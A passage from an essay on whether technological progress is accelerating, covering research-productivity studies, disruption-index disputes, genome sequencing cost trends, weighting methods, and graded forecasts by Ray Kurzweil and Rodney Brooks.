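| Cancer survival, clinical trials only | 1975–2006 | up 14-fold | down 4.8-fold |
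| American productivity growth | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

For chips, Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period, but by the end this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The result is the same in the published version (2020). The increase ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of each company's spending is counted. Counting only Intel would make it 347-fold, but Intel was tiny in 1971.

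Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research on these crops grew much faster. But cotton's research productivity rose when the measure includes research on pesticides and other crop protection.

The medical results depend heavily on how the economists measure research. They couldn't find figures for research spending on each disease, so they counted scientific publications instead. Each publication of a cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but to just over one by 2006. Counting all cancer publications, not just those of trials, almost eliminates the decline. Publications are also a weak measure of effort, since scientists can write more papers about the same amount of work. The falling number of new drugs per research dollar is firmer evidence.

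The evidence from companies is the weakest. Research productivity fell at more than 85% of the companies in the sample, by about 10% a year on average. Stanford's news release *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017) explains that the study measured a company's progress by its sales, market value, number of employees and revenue per worker. These all depend on competition and the state of the market as well as on new ideas.

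Research productivity also fell in the economy as a whole, which helps to answer an objection based on Kurzweil's theory of successive paradigms. The objection is that research might get harder within each field while new fields keep opening up, so studies of chips or corn would miss the new opportunities. The figures for the whole economy include those new fields. The size of the fall is uncertain, partly because the official measure of research effort includes spending on music, books and films.

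### How exponential growth survives

Progress can stay exponential while research productivity falls, because the growth rate is research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. In the chip industry, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while research effort rose by 6.8% a year, so chip density kept growing at a continuous rate of 35% a year. In the earlier model of computing, these rates correspond to a feedback exponent φ of about 0.8, below the 1 that Kurzweil assumed.

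With that exponent, we can estimate that if the number of chip researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, the growth rate of chip density would have halved in about 15 years. By 2014 it would have been about 9% a year, and doubling the density would have taken nearly eight years instead of two.

The growing investment that Kurzweil expected to raise the growth rate was therefore needed just to keep it constant.

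How far research productivity falls also depends on how fast researchers use up the available ideas. Chip density doubled 21 or 22 times while the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, so each doubling made the next one only about 14% harder. Corn research productivity fell at least 12-fold while yields did not quite double. Moore's law is the study's best-known example, but chip research became harder unusually slowly per doubling.

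For growth to accelerate, research effort has to rise faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. That is hard to sustain with people alone. American research effort rose by about 4.3% a year from the 1930s, doubling every 16 years, but the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever. *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, a paper from the Center for Global Development, warns that the world is producing fewer workers and potential innovators, and that scientists now take longer to learn what they need before they can contribute something new.

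### Are ideas really the problem?

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd baseline. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added about 32 million times as many transistors per unit of area as the first. Even if the latest doubling took 25 times as many researchers, each added more than a million times as many transistors as a researcher did in the first.

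Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That makes their work more relevant to the singularity argument, which is about percentage rates. The objection that they measure percentage growth also doesn't apply to their medical results, which count new drugs and years of life saved.

Researchers may also increasingly duplicate one another's work. If useful effort grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, the 18-fold increase in chip research would amount to a 4-fold increase in useful effort. Research productivity would still have fallen, but by much less.

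Guzey, a critic of the study, argues that economists should never use total factor productivity to measure innovation, because it also reflects regulation, recessions and how well companies use existing technology. This criticism weakens the study's result for the whole economy but not its results for chips and crops.

A more recent challenge, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025) by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, uses records of nearly all American companies that file patents. It examines separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. It finds that patents per researcher have risen over 46 years and that the link between patents and company growth has been fairly stable, but that the part of company growth unrelated to patents has declined.

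If they are right, something other than a shortage of ideas is holding back the economy. But patents vary in how much progress they represent, and companies may now patent smaller inventions. To check for this, they look separately at high-quality patents, and again find little evidence of a general decline. Their study seriously challenges the results for companies and the whole economy, but it doesn't explain why doubling chip density required so much more research.

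In a 2020 follow-up cited by the blog Nintil, the economists Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method to companies in Germany and China and found that research productivity was also falling in both countries.

### Have papers and patents become less disruptive?

Citations offer another way to look for a slowdown. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk examined 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million American patents. They considered a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it was based on, which suggests that it had made the older work less relevant. The score is:

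D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. The score ranges from −1 to 1. The study counted citations over five years and found that average scores for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. Scores for patents fell by 79% to 92% between 1980 and 2010.

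Even if these results are accurate, they don't show that major discoveries have become rarer. The number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant, while the number of less disruptive ones grew. This resembles the finding for chips, where much more research produced the same rate of progress.

In 2024, Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that missing data had caused the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, and a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such entries were more common among older papers, though most of the papers themselves did contain references. A plotting error had hidden these entries from the original study's charts of the scores.

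The effect can be large. Suppose papers with recorded references always have an average score of 0.02. If 30% of papers have no recorded references, the overall average is 0.31. If that share later drops to 2%, the average falls to 0.04, a decline of 87%, even though science hasn't become any less disruptive.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the fall in scores was still statistically significant when they left out papers and patents without references. They also criticised their opponents' database, which had nearly three times as many papers without references as their own.

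The reply makes it likely that some decline remains, but with millions of papers even a tiny decline can be statistically significant. The drop of more than 90% is no longer reliable. The original patent data had a similar problem because they left out citations to patents from before 1976. When Macher, Rutzer and Weder restored those citations in a 2024 study, much of the decline disappeared.

A real decline in the scores could also reflect changing citation habits. Papers now list more references, so a later paper is more likely to cite both a discovery and the earlier work it built on. Computer chips and crops therefore provide better evidence than citations that progress is getting harder.

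### Research without more researchers

The trend could reverse if research effort no longer depended on the number of people. Chip research effort had to grow by 6.8% a year to keep up with the rising difficulty, and the supply of AI computing power is growing many times faster than that. If computers could do all the work of researchers, research effort could easily grow faster than the difficulty, and progress would accelerate.

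Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* explains a model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones in which growth accelerates rapidly only if machines take over the whole process of invention. If people still have to do some sufficiently important part of it, that part limits the rest and growth remains steady. METR's assessment suggests that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, but it has not taken over the whole process.

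## What would a balanced account of technological pace require?

Chip density kept growing at a steady rate only because companies kept adding researchers, and a chart of density alone leaves out that effort. Other charts in this debate begin in a convenient year, stop before a pause or show only the best of several measures. Anyone testing whether technology in general is speeding up can avoid most of these faults by choosing the measures, the dates and a way to count research effort before looking at the data.

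### Seven rules

1. Fix the list of technologies before seeing how they have performed. Neither Kurzweil's examples nor his critics' can show what is typical. It would be better to draw at random from a list that someone made for another purpose, such as the categories of a consumer price index or the 1,757 patent domains, and to report on every technology drawn.
2. Measure what each technology can do, what it costs and how widely people use it. Silicon solar cells have become only slightly more efficient since 1999, while panel prices have collapsed.
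3. Cover the whole history, including pauses and abandoned designs. People tend to stop keeping records of technologies that fail, so a collection of survivors overstates progress.
4. Test a rising rate of improvement against a constant rate and an S-curve, using data held back from the fit. A curve with more adjustable constants usually fits the past better, even when it has only fitted the noise. Forecasting data it has not yet seen is a harder test.
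5. Record the effort. If research spending rises tenfold while the improvement rate stays the same, progress will probably slow when budgets stop growing.
6. Weight technologies by their importance to people. Halving the cost of housing would change more lives than halving the cost of hammocks.
7. State the uncertainty, because chance alone can make a steady technology seem to speed up or slow down for a decade.

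Existing studies follow only some of these rules. The patent study covered nearly every domain of technology but assumed that each one improves at a constant rate. Epoch AI tested its curves on later data but looked only at AI.

### The cost of a genome

Genome sequencing is one of Kurzweil's favourite examples. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (October 2010), he wrote that the cost of reading one letter of DNA had halved every year since the Human Genome Project began in 1990, and called the project "perfectly exponential". Sequencing would fail the first rule because it is famous for its rapid progress, so it can't show how common such progress is. But it is a good case for trying out the other rules because its official record is so detailed.

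The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked costs since 2001 at the sequencing centres it funds. The table uses figures from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. Their printed table repeats two 2015 costs in 2016 and so lists later costs three reports too late; the dates here are corrected. The last figure comes from DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*.

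| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Change per year | Pattern seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001–Oct 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | −35% | Steady decline |
| Oct 2007–Oct 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | −82% | Very rapid decline |
| Apr 2012–Oct 2014 | $5,901 | $5,731 | −1% | Stagnation |
| Oct 2014–Oct 2015 | $5,731 | $1,245 | −78% | Very rapid decline |
| Oct 2015–Nov 2018 | $1,245 | $1,392 | +4% | Stagnation |
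| Nov 2018–May 2022 | $1,392 | $525 | −24% | Steady decline |
| Whole series | $95.3 million | $525 | −44% | |

Accurate data can support opposite conclusions about pace, depending on the dates chosen. A writer who compared the first two periods in late 2011 would have found a sharp acceleration, with the time for costs to halve dropping from 20 months to 5. A critic who looked only at April 2012 to October 2014 would have found almost no progress.

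The two sudden drops coincide with new machines. According to NHGRI, the centres switched in January 2008 from Sanger sequencing, which reads stretches of 500 to 600 letters, to "second-generation" machines, which read huge numbers of shorter fragments at once. In 2015 they began using Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a system for sequencing genomes in bulk. Two early second-generation designs, 454 and SOLiD, have since left the market, but their costs remain in the series.

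In 2008, NHGRI also switched from estimating the cost of assembling a genome from scratch to estimating the cost of lining up fragments against an existing human genome. Short fragments still require more repetition, so NHGRI assumes that a second-generation Illumina machine reads each letter 30 times on average, compared with 6 times for Sanger sequencing. The cost per genome fell about 180,000-fold over the whole series, while the cost per letter read fell about 900,000-fold.

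Both NHGRI figures include labour, chemicals, equipment and basic data processing, but leave out most of the later analysis needed for a diagnosis, including finding a person's genetic variants and working out what they mean. A hospital might therefore save much less on each diagnosis.

Use of genome sequencing grew even though NHGRI's sequencing budget shrank. The budget rose from $23 million in 1996 to $199 million in 2002, then fell to $60 million in 2020. At the reported costs, the 2002 budget would have paid for at most three genomes and the 2020 budget for about 95,000. But these budgets mainly paid for sequencing and don't include what companies spent developing the machines, so we can't tell from them whether research productivity rose or fell.

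### Testing the curves on later data

The data up to October 2007 showed no sign of the coming drop. The annual fall in costs had slowed from 41% in the first three years to 27% in the next three. Extending the average decline of 35% a year would have given a cost of $1.3 million in October 2011, about 170 times the actual cost.

This episode partly supports Kurzweil's theory of successive paradigms, because a new method took over just as the old one was slowing. But a smooth accelerating curve would have predicted the timing of that change poorly, and what came next even worse. The table compares the actual cost in October 2015, $1,245, with the costs implied by four assumptions made in October 2011. The accelerating curve is a double exponential that matches the average rates before and after October 2007.

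| Assumption in October 2011 | Implied cost in October 2015 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The rate keeps rising exponentially | Less than a thousandth of a cent | More than 100 million times too low |
| The rate since 2007 continues | $8 | About 150 times too low |
| The average rate since 2001 continues | $185 | 7 times too low |
| An S-curve has just reached its limit | $7,743 | 6 times too high |

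Assuming progress had stopped would have been slightly more accurate than extending the average rate, and much more accurate than extending the acceleration. But the S-curve would also have given a wrong forecast, because in late 2014 costs would clearly have seemed to have levelled off at around $5,500, and within a year they fell to less than a quarter of that.

Over the whole series, costs halved about every 14 months, fairly close to Kurzweil's one year, but the decline was very uneven. More than half of it, on a logarithmic scale, came in the four years after October 2007. Since October 2011, costs have fallen by about 22% a year, which is slower than before the switch to the new machines. The series therefore shows enormous improvement, with one great burst, but no sign of continuing acceleration.

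Forecasts of sequencing costs are also very uncertain. In Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, the yearly shocks to these costs up to November 2020 had a standard deviation of about 0.78 on a logarithmic scale, roughly five times as large as for solar panels. At that point, the model would have forecast a cost of $21 five years later, with a 95% range from 45 cents to nearly $1,000.

Newer figures are lower, but they are companies' prices and aren't comparable with NHGRI's cost series. DataHub lists a $200 price from Illumina, dated a year after NHGRI's last figure. Front Line Genomics reports that a smaller company, Ultima Genomics, announced an $80 genome in early 2025. Adding the $80 price to NHGRI's series would make costs appear to halve every year after 2022.

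Such prices can leave out much of what NHGRI counts. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* explains that the "$1,000 genome" covered only the chemicals the machines used up. When Illumina announced that price in January 2014, NHGRI's centres were paying about $4,000. Comparing sellers' prices with one another is fairer, and these fell from $1,000 in 2014 to $80 in 2025, or about 20% a year. That is close to the official rate since 2011, so the new prices don't change the conclusion.

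### Whose progress counts most?

People who agree on every curve could still disagree about how to combine the curves. Suppose an economy has only three technologies, with the improvement rates and shares in this table.

| Technology | Improvement rate | Share of spending | Share of patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 40% a year | 2% | 50% |
| Manufacturing | 10% a year | 18% | 30% |
| Building | 0% a year | 80% | 20% |

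The technologies' average improvement is 17% a year when they are weighted equally, 23% when weighted by patents, and 2.6% when weighted by spending.

Equal weights are simple, but the result depends on how finely someone divides the list. Splitting computing into ten kinds of device would raise the average to 34%. Patents show where inventors are working, although some industries patent far more of their ideas than others. Spending shows what people are willing to pay for, but a technology can lose weight because it has become cheap, as in the earlier two-good basket, and a free service gets no weight.

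*Halfway to the Singularity* reports that Nick Bostrom suggests judging the overall pace of technological change by productivity, a measure close to spending, because it includes every innovation in proportion to its economic importance. By that measure, American progress slowed after 1970, despite the rapid advances in computing.

Weighting by spending is the best of the three for measuring how fast technology is changing most people's material lives, and weighting by patents is better for finding where invention is moving fastest. Both questions are reasonable, so an analyst should publish the results for all three weightings. If progress accelerates under only one of them, anyone claiming acceleration should say so.

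Changes in the weights can also make the average accelerate. If computing's share of patents in the example rose from 50% to 70%, while manufacturing fell to 20% and building to 10%, the average would rise from 23% to 30% without any technology improving faster. That could be a real change, because inventors would be moving into faster fields. The analyst should repeat the calculation with fixed weights to distinguish this shift from acceleration within technologies.

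### Things that had no earlier price

Wholly new products cause a different problem because they have no earlier price from which to calculate an improvement. Nobody could buy a human genome sequence in 1980, for example. Starting the price series with the Human Genome Project's budget would count a change of definition as progress. The project's planners budgeted $3 billion, or about $1 per letter, and NHGRI's first figure for the cost of sequencing a genome, in 2001, is 3% of that. But the project paid for much besides routine sequencing and required no more than one error per 10,000 letters.

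One solution is to measure how well a job gets done instead of measuring the device. A telegram and a letter sent by ship both carry a message across the Atlantic, so we can compare their speeds. This doesn't work well when the job is new, as reading a whole genome was.

Economists have another method, which goes back to John Hicks in 1940. They treat a product that doesn't exist yet as if it were on sale at a price just high enough that nobody buys it. Its arrival then counts as a fall from that price to the actual one. But nobody has observed how many people would buy at the higher prices, so economists have to assume a demand curve.

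Suppose people spend $100 million a year on a new product, and a 1% rise in its price would cut sales by 2%. If the demand curve is a straight line, buyers gain $25 million a year beyond what they pay. If the same 2% response holds at every price, they gain $100 million. Both estimates fit all the observed data.

Starting each series at the first sale avoids such guesses but leaves out some of the biggest advances. A careful account could report wholly new products separately, with a range of estimates for their value, and exclude them from the test of whether the improvement rate is rising. But the test would then provide little evidence about whether important new inventions are arriving more often.

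### Kurzweil's record

Dated forecasts are a useful second kind of evidence because nobody can choose the data after the event, though someone still has to grade them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009 and 2019, and several people have since checked his predictions.

In his own review, Kurzweil counted 147 forecasts for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning likely to come true within a couple of years. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the same material into 172 forecasts and asked nine volunteers to grade them from true to false. A second group graded them separately. In 2020 another 34 volunteers graded 105 forecasts for 2019, and *Halfway to the Singularity* reports the results.

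| Forecasts for | Graded by | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2%, plus 12% "partially correct" |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Second group of volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Much of the disagreement about Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 comes from how generously graders read the wording. Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, citing music players worn on blouses and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and when grading this he counted each processor core as a separate computer.

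Kurzweil is not the only futurist to grade his own forecasts generously. *More on technological forecasting accuracy* describes another futurist's review of his own team's forecasts, which found 66% correct and 22% essentially correct. The independent grades deserve more weight, although volunteers can misread a forecast or not know that a technology already exists.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. That seems fair, because many of the forecasts were specific and far from obvious in 1999. Among his forecasts for 2019, the volunteers rated highly the one that strong encryption would exist alongside databases that record people's every move. All of them rejected his forecast that convincing artificial touch would be widely available.

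A percentage of correct forecasts is hard to interpret, though. Some forecasts were nearly certain to come true, such as the forecast that local roads would still be conventional. Others were not independent, since many depended on computers getting faster. Caution also raises the score. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100% and explains that he mostly takes the opposite side of other people's bad bets.

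Kurzweil argues that critics make too much of small delays. He forecast that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. If one passed in 2033, he writes, his vision would still be essentially correct. This is a good reply to someone who thinks machines will take centuries to pass the test, but a weaker defence of a theory about pace, because the theory predicts the dates.

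Kurzweil was often right about the direction of change, but his dates were mostly too early. He expected a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and IBM's Sequoia reached that speed in 2012. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, many of his forecasts for 2009 were still wrong in 2012 but had come true by 2020.

Everything Ray Kurzweil forecast in 1999 may arrive ten years late, or it may take twice as long as he expected. Under either correction, what he forecast for 2009 would arrive in 2019. What he forecast for 2019 would arrive in 2029 under the first correction and 2039 under the second, so grading those forecasts again in 2029 would help show which correction is better. If it is the second, progress is running at half the speed he expected, and his forecasts for later dates will miss by more.

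### Brooks's record

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight on 1 January 2018. He has promised to grade them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. In some, he predicts that it will happen by a given year, or that it will not happen in his lifetime.

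In the latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from summer 2026, Brooks (2026) settled seven more forecasts and left 19 open. He counted six of the seven as right. For example, he had said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He had also said that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. The seventh forecast, that space tourists would be making short flights more than once a week by 2026, was too optimistic. One of the two companies offering such flights has paused them to work on Moon landings, and the other has not flown since 2024.

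Brooks scored several of these predictions before their dates had arrived. He ruled out driverless taxis in 50 large American cities before 2028 because Waymo, the leading company, served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027. He is probably right, but it would be fairer to leave the prediction open until 2028.

His clearest case of excessive scepticism also involves taxis. In 2018 he said that no major American city would have a driverless service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he repeats his earlier comment that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like such a service, "8 years earlier than I predicted". He still doesn't count the forecast as wrong, because remote staff advise cars that get stuck and the cars don't always stop exactly where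 passengers want.

The remote staff matter because they reduce the savings from having no driver. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for help at dark traffic lights that some blocked junctions. But Brooks applies the standard unevenly. He agreed to count taxis with remote help for the 50-city forecast, which he expects to win anyway, but won't count them for this one, which he would lose if he did.

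Brooks may also be grading AI too strictly. He had expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and decided in January 2026 that this had been too optimistic. But commercial chatbots had been saving notes about their users between conversations since 2024. Brooks wants something closer to human memory of events, but he originally specified only "long term context".

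Other surprises don't appear in his score because he made no forecast about them. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he wrote in 2018 and 582 times by January 2026, and he calls this growth very surprising. He correctly predicted that a new "next big thing" in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, but he had no idea it would be language models. In January 2026 he also expected Starship's development to take a very long time. It reached orbit that September but has not yet carried people.

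Brooks's and Kurzweil's percentages can't be compared, because Brooks's "no earlier than" forecasts would all have been right if technological progress had stopped in 2018, while most of Kurzweil's would have been wrong if it had stopped in 1999. A better score for a theory about pace would divide the actual wait by the predicted wait. The supercomputer Kurzweil predicted took about 13 years instead of 10, a ratio of 1.3. The San Francisco taxis, if they count as meeting Brooks's forecast, took about 6 years instead of at least 14, a ratio of 0.4 or less.

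Brooks adds that new research ideas, publicity, large-scale use and changes to the world economy all move at different speeds, a distinction missing from most technology curves. He argues that forecasters go wrong by assuming they move together. Waymo, for example, offered driverless rides in San Francisco years before Brooks expected, while most American cities still had no such service.
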